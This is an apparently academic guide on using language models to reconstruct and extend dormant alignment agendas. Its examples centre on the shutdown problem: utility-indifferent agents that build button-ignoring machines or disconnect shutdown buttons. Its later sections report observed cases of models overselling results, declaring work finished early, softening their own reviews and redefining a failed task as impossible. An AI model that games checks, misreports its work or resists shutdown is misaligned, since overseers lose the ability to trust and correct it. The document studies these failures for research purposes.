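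Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, also extracted positions before writing, but combined them with a formula. One model reduced each film review to verdicts on up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. The formula merged the verdicts, and a language model put the result into words. Another model scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they preserved contrasts between critics. LLaMA-3B, a small model, scored 1.18 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.42 when the formula merged the verdicts. GPT-5's score fell from 6.66 to 5.13. Separating the steps may therefore help weak models more than strong ones, though these scores come only from film reviews.

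The merging step is also wrong for a research dispute. The formula looks for the set of verdicts $\omega$ that is closest to the critics' verdicts $K_1, \dots, K_n$ taken together. If we simply add up the distances, it minimises

$$D(\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\omega, K_i).$$

Suppose three critics like a film's pacing and two dislike it. "Good pacing" contradicts two critics and "bad pacing" contradicts three, so the formula outputs "good" and omits the minority view. When there is a tie, Aghaebe and colleagues average the answers. Averaging may suit film reviews, but for Christiano and Yudkowsky it would produce the same error every time. A student should copy the extraction step but not the merging step.

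Another option is to tell the model to keep the conflict. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tried four prompts on conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's 1462 night attack on an Ottoman army. They had a model score the summaries from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
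| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Attribute each claim to its source and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model often chose one side's version when given the plain request. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Creanga and colleagues tested only one event and define neutrality as reporting the conflict and attributing each claim, which is almost exactly the instruction in the last prompt. Still, that instruction worked here, while the request for equal attention failed in the parliamentary debates. This may be partly because the instruction specifies what kind of sentence to write, whereas "equal attention" leaves that to the model.

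No prompt can preserve a position that is missing from the sources. For another medieval battle, Creanga and colleagues found that the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles shared only 2 of 119 citations. An account based on one side's sources can be neutral in tone and still one-sided. A student who follows links only from defenders of the basin will have the same problem.

### Extracting positions before writing

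The student should start with the source ledger and give each position its own row. The model reads one text per session and lists each claim with its author, date, reasons and conditions, and the views the author rejects. Part of the ledger for the corrigibility dispute might look like this.

| Author and date | Position | Condition or reservation | What the author rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | A corrigible agent helps its successors move closer to what the overseer wants. | It must start inside the basin. "Corrigible" has a broad sense. | That alignment is a narrow target that developers must hit exactly |
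| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Deference runs against almost any way of building a capable mind. | Corrigibility "probably" has a simple core. | That training on labelled examples will easily find that core |
| Harms, 2024 | An almost corrigible system may help developers make it more so. | Researchers understand corrigibility poorly. | That corrigibility will emerge from training on local preferences |

The last column matters most because without it, the rows for Christiano and Harms seem to agree, and a model could easily merge them. The student should check each rejection against the text and mark it as inferred if the author never names the opposing view. Two people can also seem to disagree because they use a word differently. For example, showing that an agent resists its off-switch doesn't refute Christiano unless the argument also covers his broader sense of "corrigible".

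The model writes the summary only after this, working from the rows rather than the original posts. Every sentence about what "researchers" think needs either names or a row for each person it covers. The student can search the draft for "agree", "add" and "similarly", and check that the ledger supports each one. The student then compares the draft with the conditions column and restores any missing conditions. If the summary is too short for all the conditions, cutting a whole claim is safer than keeping it without its conditions.

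Attributions need a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate about doughnuts and scored several summaries of it with BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. A summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62. Software that scores a draft's similarity to its sources may therefore pass a summary that attributes Yudkowsky's view to Christiano.

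### Disputes that really ended

A model that tries to preserve conflict can also present a settled dispute as still open. Creanga and colleagues warn of this false balance in cases where one side is demonstrably wrong. Their experiment can't show how often it happens, because they chose sources that did conflict.

In the shutdown problem, for example, Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with their 2015 correction won't give up anything to keep its successors obedient. It would be false balance to write that researchers disagree about whether the correction protects shutdown in successors. People can still dispute whether the proof's assumptions fit real machines, but that question needs its own row.

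The ledger should therefore record how each dispute ended, if it did. A valid proof can settle a question within its assumptions, and an author can concede a point or withdraw a claim. For instance, a summary of Harms's 2024 proposal should mention the flaws he later reported. But people often stop writing about a dispute in a dormant agenda without settling it. The student can then give each side's last known position with its date, and add that no later reply was found.

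A summary can include a position without giving it equal space. A commenter's one-line doubt may need only a clause beside a ten-page argument, as long as the reader can tell who raised the doubt and whether anyone answered it.

Before relying on a prompt that asks for disagreements, the student can test it on a settled point, such as whether the 2015 correction protects successors. If the model describes two camps, the prompt is creating disagreement, and the student should use it only on pairs of positions for which the ledger records a rejection.

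## When the model extends the agenda

A student with a faithful account of an agenda may ask the model to continue the work, perhaps by proposing a theorem or repairing a known failure. The source ledger can't show whether the answer is faithful, because new work has no source passage to check it against. Checking only whether the answer is true would be too lenient, since any sound theorem about off-switches would then count as continuing utility indifference.

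### A standard for new work

An extension can still be faithful to an agenda's problem. It should address the problem the authors set, keep their assumptions or specify which ones it changes, and deal with the obstacles they already found. It should also be credited to whoever proposed it, because attributing to the authors something they never said would still violate Skinner's maxim.

Whether an attempt meets this standard does not depend on whether it succeeds. CAST, for example, openly drops the requirement that the agent otherwise pursue the programmers' ordinary goal, so it is a rival to the 2015 proposal rather than a faulty continuation.

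Newcomers are most likely to miss the obstacles, because an idea that the authors refuted ten years ago can look like the obvious thing to try.

### A next step that the paper rules out

The following answer is made up for illustration:

"Soares and colleagues showed that an indifferent agent has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. The agent will therefore keep the button working. The natural next step is to let the agent maintain the button itself, so that the programmers no longer need to inspect it."

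The first sentence overstates the result, which is only that the agent won't sacrifice utility to change the probability of a press. The second doesn't follow from it, because an agent with no reason to break a button may also have no reason to maintain it. Suppose that the cable from the button is fraying, that the agent's normal work is worth 10, and that repairing the cable would reduce this to 9.99. With the 2015 correction, the agent's expected utility equals its expected normal utility given no press. It therefore expects 9.99 if it repairs the cable and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the cable alone. If the repair didn't reduce the value of its work, it would expect 10 either way and still have no reason to make the repair.

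The signal might also arrive when the agent can no longer shut down properly. The theorem about successors covers this case too, so if this agent were put in charge of its off-switch, it would devote no resources to that job.

The model could still support its claim with real quotations. Soares and colleagues write that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least tell the programmers that they have broken. Arbital describes utility indifference as a way to combine two utility functions such that "the AI wants to preserve the continued existence of the switch". Both passages describe what researchers want from a solution, but the theorem shows that the 2015 formula doesn't provide it. A ledger that will support new work therefore needs another status, "aim", so that readers don't mistake a goal for a result.

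### A modest extension that would count

The 2015 paper leaves open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and an extension could start from that question. The extension below is also invented, but it is simple enough that somebody may have published it, so a student would have to search the literature before calling it new.

Let $v_N(a_1)$ be the expected normal utility of the agent's first action given no press, and $v_S(a_1)$ its expected shutdown utility given a press. Add a small multiple $\lambda$ of $v_S(a_1)$ to the agent's utility, whether or not anyone presses the button. The expected utility of a first action becomes

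$$v_N(a_1) + \lambda\, v_S(a_1).$$

The agent will now give up $\varepsilon$ of normal utility to gain $\delta$ of shutdown utility whenever $\varepsilon < \lambda\delta$. In the earlier construction example, making the machinery obey the button lowered $v_N$ from 10 to 9.9 and raised $v_S$ from −100 to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, obedient machinery is worth 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91 and disobedient machinery is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent writes the safety software.

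A write-up of the extension has to include its drawbacks. The agent no longer behaves exactly like a maximiser of normal utility before a press, which weakens requirement 5. Doubling every value of $U_S$ would leave the preferences it represents unchanged but double the effect of $\lambda$, so someone has to decide how the two utility scales compare. A large $\lambda$ could produce the agent that wastes resources checking that it can still shut down. The agent in the coin example still builds its arm, because the arm still raises $v_N$ from 5 to 10.

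There is also a new problem. Suppose that the machinery spends half its time lifting loads, and that stopping is worth −10 during a lift and 1 at rest. If the programmers are equally likely to press the button in either state, $v_S$ is −4.5. The agent can disconnect the button during lifts by giving up 0.02 of normal utility. Every remaining press then comes when the machinery is at rest, so $v_S$ rises to 1. The gain of 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.055 exceeds the 0.02 given up, so the agent disconnects the button, which breaks requirement 2.

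The remaining claim is narrow. In the three-step model, the added term can make an agent accept a loss to keep its successors obedient, but it breaks requirement 5 and creates a new incentive to block some presses. This still counts as a faithful extension because it addresses an open question from the original paper, uses that paper's model, and identifies which requirements the added term breaks.

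### Two theorists' experience

John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research with David Lorell, described in a 2026 forum discussion how they use language models. When they are working, Lorell tries to give a model something to do at least once a day on average. Wentworth wrote that models work best as an improved search engine, finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They often write useful code, and occasionally they complete a conceptually simple but technically dense proof by combining a few such facts. He found them almost always useless for anything novel, because they string together relevant-sounding words that make no sense.

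Someone then asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better, and called on Lorell by name. One reply, which speaks for both researchers and is probably Wentworth's, said that Claude Code had sped up their coding dramatically even before Fable, though it had mediocre taste, and that it was otherwise still mostly a search engine. Another reply, apparently Lorell's, said it was too early to tell. Its writer was stress-testing both models and had found them definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well. A third comment, which seems to be the questioner's own, said the newer models made no significant difference, but its writer admitted to having become lazy about testing.

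This is informal testimony from two people who share a style of research and hadn't finished testing the newer models, but it describes the invented next step well. Every phrase in that answer comes from the subject, but the conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow.

### Stronger results, with something to aim at

Models have done much better in mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states the main results of 50 papers published in this leading journal since 2020 in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. From 17 August 2026, anyone could submit proofs to a public leaderboard. By 2 October it had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and one system, Axiom Prover, had proved all 40. Submitters could use unlimited computing power and human help, and could read the original papers. The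 systems were also given exact statements to prove, and there was good reason to expect that proofs existed because people had already proved all 50 theorems on paper.

Agents have produced strong results in alignment too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train other models out of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method outperformed the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

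Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

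Much of the agents' progress depended on those scores. An agent could see within an hour or so that an idea had failed, and it couldn't make the failure disappear by redefining deception. Chen and colleagues contrast their benchmarks with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a flawed human judgement can let an error pass. Choosing the benchmarks still took care, because when the agents optimised only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

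A dormant conceptual agenda usually has no such score, and its authors may not have settled what a score should measure. Soares and colleagues conclude that there is some question about exactly which behaviours a solution should encourage. They also expect the framework that eventually captures corrigible reasoning to look nothing like theirs. A student could invent a benchmark for how safely a system stops after its button is pressed, but the agent that disconnects its button during lifts would score very well on it.

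### When the original authors graded the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions without a ready-made score. They took the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works on tables. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

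The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Africa also objected that the traits seemed hand-picked, the training data was small and poorly justified, and one measure was potentially circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen also found no original positive contribution. Both reviewers complained that the writing obscured what the agent had done.

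Both agents had technical skill and initial ideas. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-made or synthetic data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When machine reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and never started again with a different approach.

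The second agent also changed its problem. It had to build a detector, and when its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't decline. A model extending a dormant agenda could also mistake a few failed attempts for proof that a problem can't be solved. Soares and colleagues say only that there may be no simple combination of the form they studied that meets their requirements. If a model tried three formulas and concluded that the shutdown problem was unsolvable, its conclusion would go far beyond what its attempts showed.

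Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though this agent found real data that had changed over time. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in AI research. Still, these questions were in some ways easier than extending a dormant theory, because the agents could run experiments and see that an idea had failed.

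### A valid proof of the wrong statement

In theoretical work, software can at least check whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a person or a model writes the claim as a formal statement and then writes a proof, which a program called the kernel checks. As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. The statement may still not express what the researcher meant.

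Suppose a model offers a theorem named "agent protects button". The formal statement says that if two first actions have the same expected normal utility given that the button isn't pressed, the agent doesn't strictly prefer the one that leaves the button broken. This is true and easy to prove, because the agent expects the same utility from both. Lean would accept it, since Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement. But the agent doesn't prefer the repair either, and the theorem doesn't cover a repair that lowers expected normal utility by 0.01.

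Other mismatches are harder to see. One benchmark problem assumed that $N$ was the smallest period of a pattern, and its formal version required that no smaller number be a period. But under the definition used, every pattern had period zero, which is smaller than $N$. No pattern could meet the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning, because 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is 0.

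These errors can mislead a reader and also raise a system's score. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that some formal problems omit part of the original problem or add helpful assumptions, and that a model still gets full credit for proving them.

The most useful recent measurement comes from Browning and colleagues, who wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and had people experienced in Lean review each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 (22%). In seven more, the published theorem lacked an assumption it needed, usually a trivial one. The researchers fixed all of these before releasing the statements, and nobody has found another mismatch since. They also report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements focused on open problems, has had 511 such corrections.

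Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was defective (the paper later gives 399). The warning total isn't an error rate, because many of the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author compared seven successful machine-written formalisations with the original statements and found three unfaithful. One had a placeholder in its central definition, another covered only one direction of an equivalence, and the third made the event and the probability measure trivial. The four faithful ones all came from a set of withdrawn articles that the researchers had also used to choose their software, so the true error rate could be higher.

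Browning and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to conventions that experts don't write down. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and experts may not specify which. When Browning and colleagues found a gap or an error, they corrected the statement to match what its author presumably intended, and asked the author when the intent was unclear. Someone formalising a dormant agenda may have no author to ask, so the ledger should keep the original wording and the repaired version in separate rows.

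Alignment papers also use words that have no agreed formal meaning. Soares and colleagues consider a manipulative action that sacrifices some normal utility to make a press of the shutdown button less likely, but they warn that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For instance, an agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, which would reassure the programmers and make a press less likely without manipulating anyone. A machine-checked proof that an agent never takes actions of this form would therefore not show that it never manipulates people.

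*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a result is proved separately from whether its formal statement matches the paper. A program traces whether the proof depends anywhere on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and a model judges the match. The model may misjudge the match, but it can't make an unproved result look proved.

Some automatic methods compare a formal statement with a trusted reference version, but according to *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) they can reject correct statements that take a different form. They also can't be used on a new claim, which has no reference version. *SHADOWBENCH* describes expert judgement as reliable but too slow for large evaluations, though speed matters less for an extension with only two or three theorems.

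The expert should read the statements before anyone tries to prove them, as *AI4SLT* (2026) recommends after a project to formalise statistical learning theory. In that project, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI agent's own checks. The agent kept reporting that its proofs were incomplete and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* therefore advises rechecking the statement when a proof stays incomplete.

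That warning sign appears only when the mistaken statement is false. "Agent protects button" is true, so the student would have no trouble proving it. The student has to test the statement against a case the informal claim is supposed to exclude, such as the frayed cable. The theorem allows the agent to leave the cable unrepaired, so it doesn't show that the agent protects its button.

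## Testing a reconstruction

The frayed cable example showed the gap between a theorem and its name because the two had different implications for the same case. A student can test a whole reconstruction in the same way, by looking for cases where a faithful account and a mistaken one lead to different answers. There are five such tests. The easiest takes an afternoon with the source texts, and the hardest requires help from the people who wrote them. It makes sense to start with the easier tests, to avoid taking up a specialist's time with an account that its own sources contradict.

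### Tracing claims to passages

The first test uses the source ledger. The student splits the reconstruction into individual claims, opens the passage listed for each, and judges whether someone who had read only that passage would accept the claim. Ideally, a second person repeats this for a sample of claims without seeing the first person's judgments.

Models often get these links wrong. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had GPT-4o-mini break machine-learning papers into findings, conclusions and results, summarise each, and mark the passage that supported it. Three annotators checked 139 of the summaries. They judged 77% factually accurate, and in 12% of the samples the model had marked the wrong passage. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and Dycke and Gurevych later changed the prompt to require exact text. But the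 annotators agreed only moderately, partly because some consulted more of the paper than others. Careful readers can disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, and the ledger should record when they do.

Tracing detects invented reasons, dropped conditions and views credited to the wrong person. It misses omissions, because it starts from what the reconstruction includes. The student should also pick passages from the source at random and look for each one in the reconstruction. In the 2015 paper, the student might pick a paragraph about what "shutting down" means for an agent that has started constructing a building. Soares and colleagues ask whether the agent should stop controlling its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or dismantle what it has built, which could keep parts of the agent running for days. A summary that covers only the formula omits this problem.

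Tracing claims to source passages also misses much of the drift in meaning. A passage supports the claim "the agent is indifferent to the button" even if the reader misunderstands "indifferent".

### Having a model do the checking

Tracing a hundred claims is dull, and many students will be tempted to give the job to another model. In their main experiment, Dycke and Gurevych tested how well automatic reviewers notice faulty reasoning. They took 133 accepted papers and made 391 altered versions in which the claims no longer followed from the results. In one, the claim that a method beat certain kinds of rivals became a claim that it beat all existing models. In another, a score of 0.907 became 0.807 while the conclusion stayed the same. Some edits removed a claim's conditions, which is also how summaries oversimplify an agenda. For comparison, they made 540 harmless alterations, such as changes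 to spelling or layout.

They compared each system's reviews of the altered papers with its reviews of the originals, counting comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. The faulty versions did not have a significantly different effect from the harmless ones for any of the systems. To check the method, they simulated a reviewer that mentioned each planted fault and lowered its score, and the same analysis easily detected this response to the faults.

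The experiment measured average effects, so a system may have caught a few of the faults. The models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompts were for a general review rather than a search for a particular error. Even harmless edits changed the reviews a lot. On a scale where 1 means the same assertions, the overlap between a system's reviews of an original and its reviews of harmlessly edited versions ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. So a complaint that appears in one machine review but not the next may have nothing to do with the text's content.

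In 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported a related weakness in newer models, based mostly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On difficult work that was hard to check, he found that they often oversold their results, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. A second instance, asked to review the work critically, assessed straightforward cases reasonably well. On harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When models launched their own reviewers, the instructions they wrote sometimes led to milder reviews.

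This is Greenblatt's account alone, and he was deliberately using the models near the limits of their ability. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Some parts of a reconstruction are easy to check, such as whether a quotation exists, but it is much harder to establish whether the quotation gives the authors' real reason.

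Recent models find real errors when the task is narrow, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in the theorem statements of Browning and colleagues. A student using a model as a reviewer should therefore give it one claim and one passage at a time, tell it what fault to look for, and withhold the first model's description of its own work.

The student can also measure the reviewer by planting errors. In a copy of the account, "given no press" becomes "given a press" in one place, and in another the authors "solve" a problem they left open. Suppose the reviewer catches 40% of such errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound accounts. If the chance that the real account contains a serious error was 50% before the review, then after a review with no complaints it is

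$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4.$$

So with these invented figures, a clean review lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 40%.

### Four contrast questions

Contrast questions take more preparation than tracing because the student has to know the likely misreading. For utility indifference, the misreading comes from the ordinary meaning of "indifference". It describes an agent that doesn't mind being switched off, and so leaves the shutdown button alone, keeps it working, and plans for the possibility that it will be pressed.

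| Question | 2015 paper | Familiar substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can gain 0.1 of normal utility by building machines that ignore the button. Does it build them? | Yes. It will give up nothing to keep them obedient. | No. It keeps the button working. |
| A long project is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and a short one 6. A press is almost certain before the long one ends. Does the agent choose the short one? | No. It plans as if nobody will press the button. | Yes. It allows for the interruption. |
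| The programmers tend to press the button when the agent receives very good news. Does the agent have a reason to change this habit? | Yes. | No. It doesn't care when they press. |
| Do the authors think their formula solves the shutdown problem? | No. They leave the problem open. | Yes. |

The second answer follows from the paper's fifth theorem, under which the corrected agent chooses its first action exactly as a normal-utility maximiser would if it believed that the button would not be pressed. The third answer reverses the example of the coin and the arm. Suppose heads is worth 10 and an existing arm presses the button on heads. Given no press, the coin must have landed tails, so the agent expects 0. If it removes the arm, it expects 5, so it has an incentive to remove it. Soares and colleagues warn that if people press the button on good news, the agent has the same kind of incentive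 to modify them.

Two of the correct answers are "yes" and two are "no", so a model that agrees with everything gets half of them right. It also helps to add a question on which both readings agree, such as whether the agent shuts down once it observes a press. The paper proves that it does. A model that picks the surprising answer only because it is usually right will get this question wrong.

Each test question has to specify which version of the agenda it covers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the 2015 paper's requirement that an agent not cause requests for its own shutdown, since encouraging shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that arranges for someone to press its shutdown button therefore violates a requirement of the 2015 paper, but not necessarily one of the 2026 paper.

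Later work can help to check the answer key, if the student reads the conditions on its results. *Human Control* (2023) supports the first answer, because it notes that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a possible shutdown instruction and may therefore build incorrigible subagents. But it also proves that, under several assumptions, indifference secures a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. One assumption is that the human can still shut down the agent, including any subagents. A model that had learned only the theorem's conclusion could cite a real paper in support of the wrong answer.

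After writing the key, with a passage for each answer, the student gives the reconstruction to a reader who doesn't know the agenda and asks the questions. If the reader is a model, it may remember the original paper, so the student should first ask it the questions without supplying any text. Only an improvement on that first score counts as evidence for the reconstruction. Using new settings and numbers in the questions makes memory less useful, because a model can recall the coin and the arm without being able to apply the formula.

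This test is the best of the five at detecting drift, and it also finds errors in formulas. It can't show whether the reasons in the account are the authors' own, and it misses any error that nobody thought to ask about. If the student writing the answer key shares the misreading, the key will also be wrong.

### What 15 out of 20 shows

Suppose the student writes 20 two-way questions, and a reader who has only the reconstruction answers 15 correctly. If the reader were guessing, the probability of getting at least 15 right would be

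$$\sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021.$$

Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation. To see how accurate the reader might be, we can use the Wilson interval, which gives a range of accuracies compatible with the score:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

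With $\hat p = 0.75$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%. At the low end, the reader would be wrong almost half the time. Even a perfect score would give an interval from 84% to 100%.

A score of 75% shows that the reader did better than chance, which is a low standard. If someone builds an argument on four claims that are each right 75% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 32% of the time. It also matters which answers are wrong. If all five wrong answers are about successors, the reconstruction gets the 2015 paper's main negative result wrong and still scores 75%.

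The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. The answers to five questions that all depend on the sign of one term in $f$ will probably be right or wrong together, which would make the interval too narrow.

Chance may not be the right comparison either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that predicted how a particular person would answer new questions. Their average accuracy was 0.748 with rich data about the person and 0.746 with only the person's demographics. Random answers scored 0.629, so nearly all of the improvement over chance was possible without the rich data. The student should likewise put the 20 questions to a model that knows only that the text is a 2015 paper about off-switches. If that model also gets 15 right, the test gives no evidence that the reconstruction helped.

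### Agreement between runs and models

A vote among models can't reliably replace an answer key, because the models may make the same errors. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of questions that have two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56.25% of the questions and both are wrong on 6.25%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 75% of the time, so the second model adds no information.

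Different models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, as Wu and Xiao's results showed. Repeated runs of one model are even less independent, since they differ only in the random choices made during writing. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so the student knows which point to check.

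### Predicting texts that the model hasn't seen

A reconstruction that captures how the authors reasoned should help a reader predict what they wrote elsewhere. To test this, the student sets aside a genuine text from the agenda before the first prompt and writes down questions that the text answers. A model then answers the questions using only the reconstruction, and the student compares its answers with the text.

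*MirrorMind* (2025) uses a version of this test that is easier to score. A model receives an author's recent papers and picks which of ten candidate papers the author wrote next. Random guessing is right 10% of the time. A student who copies this design should choose the other nine papers from neighbouring agendas, because otherwise the topic alone may reveal the answer.

This test finds accounts that repeat the supplied texts correctly but don't explain them. A string of accurate quotations, for example, would pass the tracing test but predict very little. A faithful account can also fail if the authors changed their minds in the held-out text, because an accurate description of their earlier view then gives the wrong prediction. When an agenda is small, holding texts back also removes a large share of the evidence. With only twelve papers, setting three aside removes a quarter of it. The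 student can restore them later and rewrite the account, but can't then use those papers to test the new version.

The test also fails if the held-out text was in the model's training data, because the model may then be reproducing the answer rather than working it out. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote each of more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025, and avoided this problem, called contamination, by using models trained before those papers appeared. That is rarely possible for a dormant agenda. The 2015 paper went online in 2014, years before today's models were trained, and parts of its material are also on Arbital and LessWrong.

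The student therefore needs a text that never went online, such as an old draft, email or set of meeting notes that a former researcher is willing to share. A recent retrospective by someone who worked on the agenda could also work if it appeared after the model's training ended, but it will contain hindsight. The student also has to turn off web search and check that none of the supplied texts quotes the held-out text.

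One check for contamination is to give the model the opening lines of the held-out text and ask it to continue word for word. If it can, it has seen the text, but even if it can't, it may have learned the contents from someone else's discussion. Copying from the supplied texts causes a similar problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that one model reused so many sentences and phrases from the example texts that its output could not count as genuine imitation. The paper recommends checking for overlap as well as style, and a student can do the same with a model's predictions.

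### Asking specialists to find the machine's answer

In the fourth test, people who know the agenda well read unlabeled genuine and machine-written answers to the same question and try to pick out the genuine one.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and colleagues, tested whether people could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, then put ten philosophical questions to him and to the model, which answered each question four times. Judges saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. Other participants were right about 24% of the time, close to guessing.

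If the researchers had tested only the last group, the model would have looked almost perfect. All the judges saw the same texts, so the difference came from what they knew. The researchers themselves said the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views.

One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. The experts' most common choice, picked by 11 of the 25, was the model's answer that some existing robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the experts had good reason for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was known for the view that anything has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, and he explicitly included chess machines. He became much more sceptical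 about AI late in life, but those later writings are a small part of his work. The model's answer was arguably closer than Dennett's own to the body of his writing, but it was still wrong about what he thought when he was asked.

Judges look for what they expect the author to write, so an unfaithful answer can be hard to distinguish from the author's. A faithful answer can also fail this test because of its style. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style, which was wittier than the model's. Judges would easily tell an accurate account in plain prose from Dennett's own writing.

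The experiment used GPT-3, which developers have since replaced many times. Later studies mostly address different questions. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated anonymous answers by human experts and by AI once a year for three years. The human answers scored significantly higher in 2023, the two were nearly level in 2024, and the AI answers scored higher on all six measures in the final year. The philosophers rated the quality of the answers, so the results can't show whether a model represents a particular person's views.

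Other studies test only whether reviewers can tell if a human or a machine wrote a text, which they can do without knowing whether its claims match a source. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists several in which professionals couldn't tell, including eight spine surgeons and trainees reading application statements and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists reading advice. Physicists did better in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), where four experts correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, made no mistakes.

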